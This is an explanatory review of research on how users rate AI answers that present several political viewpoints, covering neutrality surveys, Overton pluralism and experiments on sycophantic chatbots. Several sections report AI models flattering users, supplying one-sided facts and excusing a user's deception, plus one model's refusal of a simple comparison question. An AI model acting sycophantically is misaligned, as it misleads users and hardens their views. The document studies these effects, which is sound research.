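# How users judge AI answers that present multiple viewpoints: preference, trust and perceived bias

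## What a multiple-viewpoint answer is and how reactions to it are measured

People ask chatbots political and moral questions, including some that have divided their societies for decades. The large language model behind a chatbot (a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text) can argue for one position, decline to answer, or present several positions and let the reader decide. Developers have recently had reasons to want the last of these. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that AI companies have responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.

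Researchers disagree about whether users like such answers. Some expect people to value balance whichever party they support. Others expect people to prefer answers that agree with them, and to mistake those answers for neutral ones. Research on news audiences suggests that people with strong convictions tend to see even-handed coverage as slanted against them, so a balanced answer could annoy both sides. Most of the relevant experiments used American participants recruited in 2025 and 2026, and their results may not hold in countries with different political divisions.

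### Four answers to one question

An AI system asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty could respond in several ways. A single-side answer argues for one side. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, quotes one from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which called for abolition because human life keeps its value even after a terrible crime. It left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter murder. A balanced answer sets out the main opposing views and endorses none. A Google model answered the same question this way, acknowledging uncertainty, making strong arguments for both sides and ending with the observation that the states remain divided. In a vague hedge, the system might say that capital punishment is a complex and sensitive subject, that people feel deeply about it, and that anyone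 forming an opinion should weigh the matter with care. In a refusal, it would say that it does not discuss political topics.

The hedge and the refusal take no side, but they differ from the balanced answer because they present no views. Someone who knew nothing about capital punishment could learn from the Google answer why thoughtful people end up in each camp, but from the hedge only that the subject is touchy. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) distinguish refusal from "avoidance", a related remark that leaves the question unanswered, and both from "reasonable pluralism", a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls for a response that presents all reasonable viewpoints. In their example of avoidance, someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools serve children between 5 and 18. Avoidance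 can also favor a side unintentionally. If the model replies that schools currently get 30% of the budget, a reader may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

Lumping the types together would spoil the measurements, and the direction of the error would depend on the measure. Refusals often frustrate users, so counting them as balanced answers would drag down the apparent helpfulness of balance. On a measure of political slant they would flatter it, because a refusal leans nowhere. (A model that refused only the questions of one camp would still be biased as a system, as Fisher and colleagues point out, however blank each refusal looked.)

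A multiple-viewpoint answer can be hard to distinguish from a hedge. Harrison reports that models instructed to be neutral used more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides", and a hedge contains little besides such words. A multiple-viewpoint answer also gives arguments. Fisher and colleagues used a language model to sort answers into types, and when two people checked 15 outputs from each dataset, the agreement rate was 75%, so automatic counts of balanced answers deserve some caution.

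A model's default answer, given without instructions about stance, can be any of the four. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave pluralistic answers to 99.3% of political-opinion prompts, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21%. Newer models have since replaced both. Because defaults vary this much, experimenters often create balanced answers to a set format. Stray and colleagues had a model argue each side separately, then merge the arguments into four paragraphs: an opening, one paragraph per side at equal length, and a closing on the trade-offs that endorsed neither. The merged answer could not exceed 150 words, and each side came first for half of the questions. Findings about "balance" from such a study apply to short, symmetrical, two-sided texts, and users might react differently to a long, untidy survey of opinion.

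### Covering the views and being neutral between them

Overton pluralism is the idea that a model should present the whole range of reasonable views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) adapted the term from political science, where the "Overton window" is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The paper defines an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people of varied backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. For a question *x*, the window *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers. A model *M* is Overton-pluralistic when *M(x) = W(x)*, meaning that its output contains every reasonable answer and no others. A single response can meet this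 definition if it combines all the reasonable answers.

Because the definition of a reasonable answer accepts either evidence or popular support, a claim that the evidence has refuted still counts as reasonable if a large minority believes it. A model that followed the definition strictly would present that claim beside the truth, which critics of journalism call false balance. Sorensen and colleagues recognize this danger. They allow further top-down restrictions, for instance on safety grounds, and suggest that a model state how much support or certainty each answer has, though they add that models at the time did this poorly. The death penalty debate involves both an empirical question, whether executions deter murder, and a moral one, whether a state may kill its prisoners.

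Two sides seldom cover the full range of reasonable views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, grouped Americans by their views on gun control and found six distinct positions. An answer with one paragraph for stricter laws and one for gun rights would be balanced in the ordinary sense but might still leave several of those groups unrepresented.

Coverage also differs from neutrality. An answer can mention every position but give the favoured one most of the space, and a centrist answer can seem neutral to readers while leaving out views far from the centre. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate Overton pluralism with a proposal for car-free streets. Residents might want broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, or no change. The test is whether the answer covers the positions people hold,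 not how evenly it treats them. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism "may never be completely neutral" but defend it as the fairer way to respond.

There is some evidence that covering more viewpoints and appearing neutral can conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' coverage of viewpoints, using a measure they call the OvertonScore, with the slant that readers had perceived in the same models. Models with better coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models and 15 questions, and a correlation that strong would appear by chance about a third of the time among seven unrelated points. The result therefore helps illustrate the difference between coverage and perceived neutrality, but it doesn't prove that they conflict.

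### What researchers ask readers

Stray and colleagues asked readers to rate their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. Five statements were about the text: that the reader approves of it, that it is fair, that it is biased against the reader's view, that it includes that view, and that it summarises the issue well. The other two were about the system that produced it: that the reader can trust it and would use it again. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree) and averaged them within each camp. A camp's approval score, for example, is its average rating for "I approve of this AI response".

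Approval is the broadest of these outcomes. It shows whether a group is content with an answer but not why, since agreement, tone, length and clarity all affect the rating. Ratings of helpfulness or quality have the same weakness, and they also depend on the task. Someone drafting a speech against the death penalty will rate a balanced answer lower for reasons unrelated to bias.

Perceived slant is the political direction in which readers say an answer leans. If both Democrats and Republicans say an answer leans left, partisan grievance is a poor explanation for their judgment, but it is still a perception. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who helped design a large study of perceived slant, warned in Harrison's article that answers users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that factually correct answers may not seem neutral.

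A fairness rating comes closest to measuring whether an answer treats both sides decently, and a reader can rate an answer as fair without much wanting it. To measure representation, Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked, "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" An opponent of the death penalty could give the highest rating to an answer that argues only for abolition, so this question measures coverage only when people from every side answer it.

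When readers report their trust in a system, or their intention to use it again, after a single short text, they are predicting their future behaviour without committing to anything. High trust is not evidence that the system deserves it. An actual choice between systems is better evidence of what people will do, because they have to give up one thing to get another. But speed, habit and manner affect that choice as well as the handling of politics, and the choice alone does not show which factor decided it.

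Stray and colleagues found that the seven ratings were correlated. The rating least correlated with the others was "biased against my view", the only statement where agreement counts against the answer. The researchers conclude that all seven measure a single attitude, much as earlier work on news credibility found for accuracy, fairness and completeness. This makes it more reasonable to compare a study that asks about trust with one that asks about approval. But a change in the answer can still move some ratings more than others, as it did in their results.

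How a study decides which side a reader is on also matters. Stray and colleagues asked people for their position on the issue itself, such as whether they favoured capital punishment for people convicted of murder. The study Hall worked on reported its results by party. These methods would sort people quite differently on capital punishment, because Stray and colleagues found that views on it line up only loosely with the divide between liberals and conservatives. Democrats and Republicans would each include both supporters and opponents.

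### Three ways to collect a reaction

The simplest design shows a reader one answer and asks for a rating. In the study by Stray and colleagues, participants read one randomly selected answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it or under what instruction. Researchers can compare the approval ratings across groups, and the design resembles ordinary use, in which a person gets one reply. Its weakness is that readers won't notice when an answer omits an argument they have never encountered, such as the argument from deterrence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a variant in which each person rated eight models' answers to the same question, so by the last one they had a fair idea of what an answer could contain.

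In a side-by-side design, people judge which of two answers has more of some quality. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), researchers showed Americans anonymised answers from different models head to head and asked them to assess the partisan slant. People notice small differences this way that a five-point scale would miss, but the comparison only ranks the answers, so the less slanted of the two may still be slanted. How people judge an answer also depends on the one it is paired with. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that an answer which presents many views may look more "biased" in such a comparison even though it covers more.

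In the most realistic design, people talk with one or more systems and then choose which to keep using. They can ask their own questions, push back and see how the system responds. The researcher has less control, however, because no two participants read the same text. The researcher is therefore comparing the instructions given to the systems, and a difference in warmth or wordiness can be mistaken for a difference in balance.

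These designs can return different verdicts on the same person. Suppose that Ruth, an invented reader, opposes the death penalty and sees both an answer that argues for abolition and a balanced one. On the five-point scale she responds like this:

| What Ruth is asked | Answer for abolition | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This AI response is fair" | 4 | 4 |
| "I approve of this AI response" | 5 | 4 |
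| Which of the two would you keep? | chosen | not chosen |

Ruth can consistently think the balanced answer treats people decently and still prefer to read the other one. If readers like her rated both answers, they would judge them equally fair but approve of the balanced one slightly less. If they had to choose between the two, a large majority would choose the other one. Real ratings show the first two parts of this pattern. Stray and colleagues found that agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2% lower on average for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side, while approval fell further.

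Reactions like Ruth's are also used to train chatbots. Preference data are records of which of two or more answers people chose or rated higher. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like that answer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher numbers, including on questions that no person has ever rated. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model can learn only from what the records contain. Ruth's choice is recorded as a win for the answer that agreed with her, but her opinion that the balanced one was fair is recorded only if somebody asked for it and kept it. Sorensen and colleagues object that such methods fit the model to an "average" preference and treat the differences between people as noise. Wu and Bodhwani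 likewise describe training that collapses differing judgements into a single preferred response or reward signal. If a supporter of the death penalty rates the same pair and picks the balanced answer, each answer has won once, and a reward model with no information about the two raters will score them equally.

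## The view that users of every party prefer unslanted answers

Political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University have made the best-known case that people of every party want neutral political answers from AI. In 2025 they asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents from both parties noticed a lean to the left, and instructing the models to be neutral reduced it. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a lean highest in quality. If Hall's interpretation is correct, developers can satisfy both parties with the same neutral answer.

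### From paired answers to a slant score

The researchers wanted questions that ordinary users might type. Their topics included police funding, school vouchers, gun control, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Harrison reports that the researchers also added some questions that respondents suggested. The models received standing instructions (a "system prompt") with each question. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, gives most of the wording: write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, don't mention the prompt and don't give "the essay" a title. The instructions also set a length.

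Respondents then compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer told Fox Business that the researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction. Because respondents could answer "both" or "neither", the researchers could calculate what share of a model's answers people considered biased at all. The study's 180,126 assessments come to exactly 18 per respondent.

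Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the last step was to average these judgements for each model. Negative scores indicate a lean toward the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02.

Very different sets of judgements can produce the same average. Suppose that each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic lean, 0 for no lean and +1 for a Republican lean. A model would score −0.17 if 17% of judgements placed it on the left and the rest found no lean. It would get the same score if 45% placed it on the left, 28% placed it on the right and 27% found no lean. Most people would be content with the first model, but nearly three-quarters would see the second as slanted. Gemini's score also averages some leans in opposite directions. Fox Business reports that respondents saw a Democratic lean on six topics, a Republican lean on three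 and no lean on 21.

### A lean that both parties noticed

Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). They saw a left lean in one widely used model on 24 of the 30 topics, and in o3 on 27, with no lean on the other three. OpenAI's models collectively had the strongest perceived lean, which Harrison puts at four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, which Elon Musk founded, had the second strongest, although xAI advertised its commitment to unbiased output.

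Republicans perceived a stronger lean than Democrats did in the models of all eight companies, but Democrats also perceived a lean in the models of seven. Some of these leans must have been slight, since Harrison also reports that the overall averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Hall later reported another round of the survey, covering major models released by late summer 2025. Respondents now saw the strongest lean to the left in Grok, xAI's model, and Gemini was the only major model in which they saw no noticeable left lean. Hall also broke down the ratings of five models by party. Republicans saw more left-wing slant in every model than Democrats or independents did, but Democrats also saw left-wing slant in three of the five.

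Respondents from both parties reported the lean, so partisan grievance can't easily explain it. Something in the texts must have given both groups the same impression, even if party affected its strength. The scores are specific to American politics because respondents judged whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans, and a country with five parties would need a different scale.

The researchers do not think respondents were simply mistaking facts for bias, because they chose topics that depend mainly on values, and members of both parties and independents saw slant across many of them. This reply works well for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the policy, but less well for tariffs. A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm,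 and that Republicans used to cite it proudly. A model that reports this evidence today may seem to favour Democrats because the Republican position has changed.

### How typical the answers were

The standing instructions may have made the models look more one-sided than they are in ordinary use. The evidence is a later test of newer models, in June 2026, when Schaul put the study's questions to six models for the *Washington Post* and a reporter classified the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. No panel of readers rated the answers, so the results describe their content and not their perceived slant. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while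 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Google and OpenAI were again at opposite ends, but DeepSeek, whose earlier models readers had seen as close to neutral, was now near OpenAI.

Schaul used the same instructions as the original study, except that he limited answers to 30 words, fewer than the researchers had allowed. The LessWrong critic repeated his test and then removed the restrictions one at a time. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers dropped to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the standing instructions. The critic then excluded questions that didn't reflect a live disagreement between the parties, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. He kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5's left-only share on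 the remaining questions was 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8's was zero, down from 38% in the critic's repeat of Schaul's test.

The critic suspected the sentence about not giving "the essay" a title, since an essay usually argues for something, but the differences between versions of that sentence were within the margin of error. The respondents in 2025 read longer answers than Schaul's, so the effect of his word limit doesn't directly apply to them. They did read answers written under the other instructions, so a "default answer" in this study means a model's answer to a request for a short essay in plain language. Someone using the same model through its ordinary chat page could have received a more even-handed answer.

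This weakens the study as a description of what chatbots tell people. It weakens the claim about preferences less, because readers can prefer unslanted text to slanted text regardless of how often models produce either.

### The instruction to be neutral

The researchers also tested a remedy by adding a request for neutrality to the models' instructions and showing respondents the resulting answers. These contained more ambivalent language, including "balance" and "careful consideration". Respondents perceived less slant in them, and the Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, notes that the reduction was particularly clear among Republicans. Harrison reports that users also thought the neutral answers were better, trusted them more and were more likely to consider using the model that wrote them. Grimmer drew a commercial lesson from this, since AI companies want people to come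 back.

Versions of the paper's abstract differ on whose interest in using the models increased. One reports more interest among users "on average". In the version Marginal Revolution reprinted in May 2025, the researchers attribute the gain to Republican users and call it modest. Both can be true, because a gain among Republicans alone would raise the average. The second version is more specific and claims less, so it is safer to use.

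The difference matters because a gain among Republicans could reflect a preference for neutrality or for agreement. The default answers leaned left, so the instruction made them more neutral by moving them to the right, closer to Republicans' opinions and further from Democrats'. Democrats' interest in using the model should therefore have risen if they mainly wanted neutrality and fallen if they mainly wanted agreement. The abstract mentions neither change. This is mildly encouraging for Hall's view, since a strong dislike of neutral answers among Democrats would have been an important finding, but it doesn't show that Democrats wanted them.

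It is also unclear what people liked about the neutral answers. Hall told Schaul that people appreciate a model that makes the effort to describe all the different arguments. The instruction may well have produced more arguments, but it also added cautious wording, which is found in vague answers as well as balanced ones. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing a confident text that gives arguments for both sides with a cautious text that gives none.

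Hall's own history of the American press in Free Systems is a reason to be cautious about the reported interest in future use. He cites the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that almost 90% of urban daily newspapers covering politics in 1870 advertised a connection to a party. Twentieth-century newspapers increasingly competed by offering neutral facts. Then cable television, talk radio and the internet brought back partisan news, which drew large audiences. Americans have supported both kinds of news at different times, so a survey answer about a short text is weak evidence of which kind of chatbot they would keep using.

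### Quality ratings and the echo chamber

Hall's most direct evidence about preferences comes from quality ratings. He grouped answers by whether evaluators had found them slanted toward Republicans, slanted toward Democrats or unslanted, and compared the average ratings given by Republicans, Democrats and independents. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than the other evaluators did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers. However, Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than either kind of slanted answer.

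Hall concludes from this that Americans on the whole want neutral answers to contentious questions, "at least in our study", rather than "sycophantic" AI that repeats their political views back to them. He told Schaul, more strongly, that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party. He limits the claim to questions on which values compete or the evidence is mixed. Where the evidence is overwhelming, he thinks a model should say so, and he criticises Google's Gemini for declining in February 2024 to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Musk's memes.

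If the inference is right, developers who give users what they like could end up with chatbots that give unslanted answers, which would ease worries about political echo chambers. But the three researchers were less optimistic in May 2025, when they told Fox Business that there was "a real danger" of personalised models creating echo chambers, especially when developers instruct a model to provide content that users "like". That danger exists only if many people like hearing their own opinions.

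### Whether one reaction could produce both ratings

Hall took the quality ratings from the same pool of evaluators who judged slant, but he does not say in his essay whether he classified each answer as slanted or unslanted by each reader's own judgement or by the average judgement of many readers. The quality comparison would support quite different conclusions under the two methods.

Suppose he used each reader's own judgement. Someone who likes an answer, for whatever reason, may then call it both good and unslanted, while someone who dislikes it calls it poor and slanted. An invented example shows how far this could go. A hundred people read exactly the same answer. Sixty like it and give it 4 out of 5 for quality, and forty dislike it and give it 2. Those who like it are also more inclined to say that it has no slant:

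| Readers of one answer | "Not slanted" | "Slanted" |
|---|---|---|
| Like it (quality 4) | 48 | 12 |
| Dislike it (quality 2) | 10 | 30 |
| Average quality rating | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The "unslanted" answer appears more than a point better than the "slanted" one, although both are the same text and nobody in the example prefers neutrality. The gap appears because people's general liking for the answer affected both ratings.

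Users may like answers they see as unslanted partly because they agree with them. A Democrat who agrees with a left-leaning answer may see no slant in it, and her high quality rating would then count as evidence that users prefer unslanted answers. The study gives some reason to suspect this, since Democrats saw less left-wing slant than Republicans did in the same models. Some answers that Democrats considered unslanted and excellent may therefore have seemed slanted to Republicans. If so, the ratings would show that people dislike what they recognise as slant, but people could still like slant they don't recognise.

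Ratings of AI answers tend to be correlated with one another, as they were in the study by Stray and colleagues. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall acknowledged a similar problem when they told Fox Business that a "like" on a chatbot's answer is a useful signal but doesn't show whether the reaction had anything to do with slant. A high rating for quality doesn't show this either.

At least some respondents, though, seem to have judged the direction of an answer's slant separately from how much they liked the answer. Liking might explain why a reader calls an answer slanted, but it doesn't explain why Democrats so often said that the slant favoured Democrats. A Democrat who simply disliked an answer would have more reason to accuse it of favouring Republicans.

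Hall's inference is stronger if he instead sorted the answers by the average judgement of many readers. One Democrat's agreement with an answer could then hardly change its classification, and a preference among Democrats for answers that the public considered neutral would be real evidence against the idea that people want agreement. The answers would still differ in other ways. A model that writes clearly and knows the subject well might produce answers that seem both better and less slanted, and readers might be responding to the clarity. Comparing neutral and slanted answers from the same model to the same question would remove much of this problem.

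The neutrality experiment comes closer to that comparison. The researchers decided which answers received the neutral instruction, so a reader's liking for an answer couldn't determine its group. The neutral answers' higher quality ratings are therefore better evidence than the sorted ratings that people prefer neutral answers to the models' defaults. But a default answer that leans left is a poor substitute for an answer written to suit the reader, particularly if the reader is a Republican. To test whether people prefer neutrality to agreement, researchers need to compare how readers react to balanced answers and to answers that argue for their own side. Stray and colleagues made this comparison, and the balanced answers received slightly lower approval on average across readers.

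## The view that users prefer agreement and take it for neutrality

The case against Hall's conclusion comes mostly from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support. Hall takes the problem seriously. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he recalls that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and quickly withdrew the update because the model had begun echoing users' assumptions and moods instead of challenging them. In experiments where some people talk with a chatbot that agrees with them and others with one that opposes them, people generally prefer the one that agrees. They also tend to think it is unbiased, which is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to measure bias.

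### Political conversations with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. Hedrih (2026) describes the four versions of the conversation in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. One chatbot was told to validate and affirm the participant's perspective, and another to question the participant's beliefs and introduce other perspectives. A third had no added instructions, and the fourth, a control, talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment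 repeated the procedure with 1,019 people and a newer model, GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more than the disagreeable one and consistently chose to interact with it. Talking with it also made them more likely to think they were above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, their political attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty rose by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made people less certain, and their attitudes ended up 2.28 points less extreme than those of people who had talked about pets. These shifts are small, but they followed a single brief conversation.

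Hruschka and Appel (2026) also found that disagreement moderated people's views in an independent experiment, *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. People who heard counterarguments from a chatbot on topics such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine held less extreme views afterwards than people who had discussed something non-political.

Rathje and colleagues had expected the unmodified GPT-4o to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot resembling ChatGPT was sycophantic on average across 30 tasks, yet conversations with it depolarised people's choices. So an ordinary amount of agreement doesn't necessarily push people towards extremes. Even so, *AI Pandering* reports that when researchers posed as liberal and conservative users, ordinary chatbots moved towards endorsing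 the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

The most important result on perceived bias is that participants viewed the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Yet both had one-sided instructions, one to support whatever the participant believed and the other to challenge it. An observer who read the instructions would call both biased, so participants were wrong only about the agreeable one.

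Hedrih notes that the paper was still a preprint in January 2026 and had not been peer reviewed. But the result about bias did not depend on a single model or topic, since the researchers changed both between experiments.

### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot typically gives users facts that support their opinion and also tells them that their opinion is a good one. Either the facts or the validation could make people more extreme, so Rathje and colleagues separated the two in the third experiment, with 1,183 participants and models from three companies (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). They made two versions of both the agreeable and the disagreeable chatbot, one that supplied facts about the topic and one that only validated or only disagreed with the user's opinion.

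When the chatbot supplied facts, people it agreed with ended up with more extreme attitudes than people it disagreed with. The researchers found no such difference when it supplied none. They conclude that one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, and that validation caused the enjoyment.

Selected facts can mislead even when all of them are true. Suppose ten good studies examine whether a gun law reduces deaths, and six find that it does and four that it doesn't. A chatbot optimized only for agreement could describe three of the six to a supporter of the law and three of the four to an opponent. Both users would read only true statements, but each would become more confident in their view if they took the three studies for a fair sample.

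Users are mistaken when they treat the chatbot's support as evidence. How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the belief is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. If a chatbot supports every user, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio, so its support should not change anyone's mind. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who ask whether films are getting longer and people who ask whether they are getting shorter are both likely to hear that they are on to something. But each person normally asks only one question, and so never sees the chatbot agree with the opposite view.

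This suggests one reason why readers might mistake agreement for neutrality. Readers seldom notice that an unfamiliar argument is missing, so a supporter of gun control is more likely to spot gaps in her own side's case than in the other side's. Her rating of bias would then reflect the omissions she can detect, and she could rate a balanced answer low on bias because it includes the arguments she would look for. If people instead call an answer biased simply because they dislike being contradicted, they would rate a balanced answer as more biased. The third experiment separates the causes of extremity and enjoyment, but it doesn't show which explanation accounts for the ratings of bias.

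Since validation and one-sided facts have different effects, a chatbot might be able to keep some of the pleasant manner without the selective evidence. Hruschka and Appel tested a related idea with two chatbots that both argued against the participant. One was firm and direct, while the other accepted other positions and asked questions. People who talked with the more accepting chatbot felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them and were more willing to have further conversations across the partisan divide.

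### Affirmation in personal conflicts

The most detailed evidence on trust comes from a different kind of conversation, in which people wanted advice about conflicts with friends, partners and relatives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. *Science* published it in March 2026, and an October 2025 preprint had two experiments.

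In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all four, the forum's users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards they rated how right they had been, whether they would try to repair the relationship, and what they thought of the chatbot.

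People who received affirmation felt more in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of the replies about 9 to 15% higher across the experiments. In the live conversations, they also rated the affirming chatbot a little under half a point higher on both capability and integrity, on a scale from 0 to 7, and rated their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

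The researchers rewrote the same replies in a friendly tone and in a neutral, machine-like one. Affirmation changed people's view of their own conduct in both versions, so a warm, chatty style did not account for the effects on judgement. *AI Chatbots and Trust*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, reproduces an example of affirmation that sounds detached. A user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model's reply described this as unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. The reply excuses the deception, but its measured wording makes it sound like an assessment.

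After the conversation, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wrote a few sentences about their impressions, and the researchers used GPT-4o to find reflections that called the chatbot objective, fair or unbiased. In the October 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 7% of reflections on the affirming version and 8% on the non-affirming one did so, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.18). The team calls this analysis limited and exploratory because people may think a chatbot is objective without saying so.

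This finding suggests only that affirmation did not make a chatbot seem noticeably less objective, which is a weaker claim than the one from Rathje and colleagues. It doesn't suggest that criticism made a chatbot seem biased, since people whose conduct the chatbot had condemned praised its objectivity at least as often. If perceptions of neutrality depended entirely on agreement, the affirming version should have received most of the praise. The studies' different measures may explain part of the discrepancy. Rathje and colleagues measured perceived bias for every participant, while Cheng and colleagues counted spontaneous remarks, which fewer than one in ten people made.

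One of the experiments with imagined disputes asked all participants how objective the adviser was. Affirmation made people surer that they were right and less inclined to repair the relationship, and these effects were stronger among those who considered the adviser more objective. The researchers did not control who held that belief, though, and people may have called the adviser objective because they found the advice convincing.

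### From agreement to ratings of bias

Rathje and colleagues kept the chatbots about equally one-sided but varied whether they favoured the participant's view. Ratings of bias changed greatly, so they must depend heavily on agreement. A low bias rating therefore can't by itself show that an answer was neutral.

A simple formula makes it easier to see how far the argument goes. Place answers on a line from −1 (entirely for one side) to +1 (entirely for the other), with an even-handed answer at 0. Let *a* be the answer's position and *r* the reader's. If readers judge bias by an answer's distance from the middle, perceived bias grows with |*a*|. If they judge it by distance from their own opinion, it grows with |*a* − *r*|. For an invented reader at +0.8, the two rules give these scores:

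| Answer | Distance from the middle, \|*a*\| | Distance from the reader, \|*a* − *r*\| | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reader (+0.8) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Balanced (0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opposes the reader (−0.8) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If people judged bias only by an answer's distance from the middle, they would have rated the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots equally biased. Rathje and colleagues' result rules that out. But a reader who used both distance from the middle and distance from her own view would also find the opposing answer far more biased than the agreeing one. If she weighted the two equally, as in the last column, the balanced and agreeing answers would seem equally biased. If she gave slightly more weight to distance from the middle, the balanced answer would seem the least biased of the three, as Hall would expect.

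Participants called the agreeable chatbot unbiased, not just less biased than the other, which suggests that distance from the political middle mattered little to them in those conversations. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall suggests the opposite, because many Democrats noticed that answers favoured Democrats. However, a moderate Democrat who reads an answer well to the left of her own opinion would say that it leans left whether she compares it with the middle or with her own opinion, so the survey doesn't settle the question either.

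The difference matters for anyone who averages ratings from a politically mixed panel. Suppose that half the panel stands at +0.8 and half at −0.8, and that everyone rates an answer's bias as its distance from their own opinion. A balanced answer, at 0, would get 0.8 from everybody. An answer at +0.8 would get 0 from one half and 1.6 from the other, which also averages 0.8. Every answer between the two camps would get this same average, so the panel's average would not show whether an answer was balanced or partisan. Averaging each camp's ratings separately would show this.

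### An opponent in place of a balanced chatbot

These experiments provide much better evidence for comparing agreement with opposition than with balance. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbot introduced other perspectives to challenge the participant, whereas a balanced answer would also have included the participant's side.

Cheng and colleagues used a harsher contrast in their live experiment. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Either party to the conflicts could have had a point, so the second chatbot condemned users whether or not they deserved it, which gave them good reason to trust it less. *AI Chatbots and Trust* describes this as a comparison of sycophantic and "balanced" responses, which makes it sound as if users rejected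 balance.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Someone who confesses to a lie and gets practical suggestions without criticism may reasonably feel that the adviser sees nothing wrong. Trained readers also had trouble telling neutral replies from implicit approval. Two students sorted 800 replies into four types (non-affirming, explicitly affirming, implicitly affirming and neutral) and agreed on only 49% of them. Agreement rose to 84.4% when the researchers considered only the non-affirming and explicitly affirming types.

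The same may not be true of politics. A balanced answer on gun control explicitly states the case against the reader's view, so she is less likely to mistake it for approval. Experiments would need to include a neutral or balanced chatbot to test whether she would consider its answer less biased than one that agrees with her.

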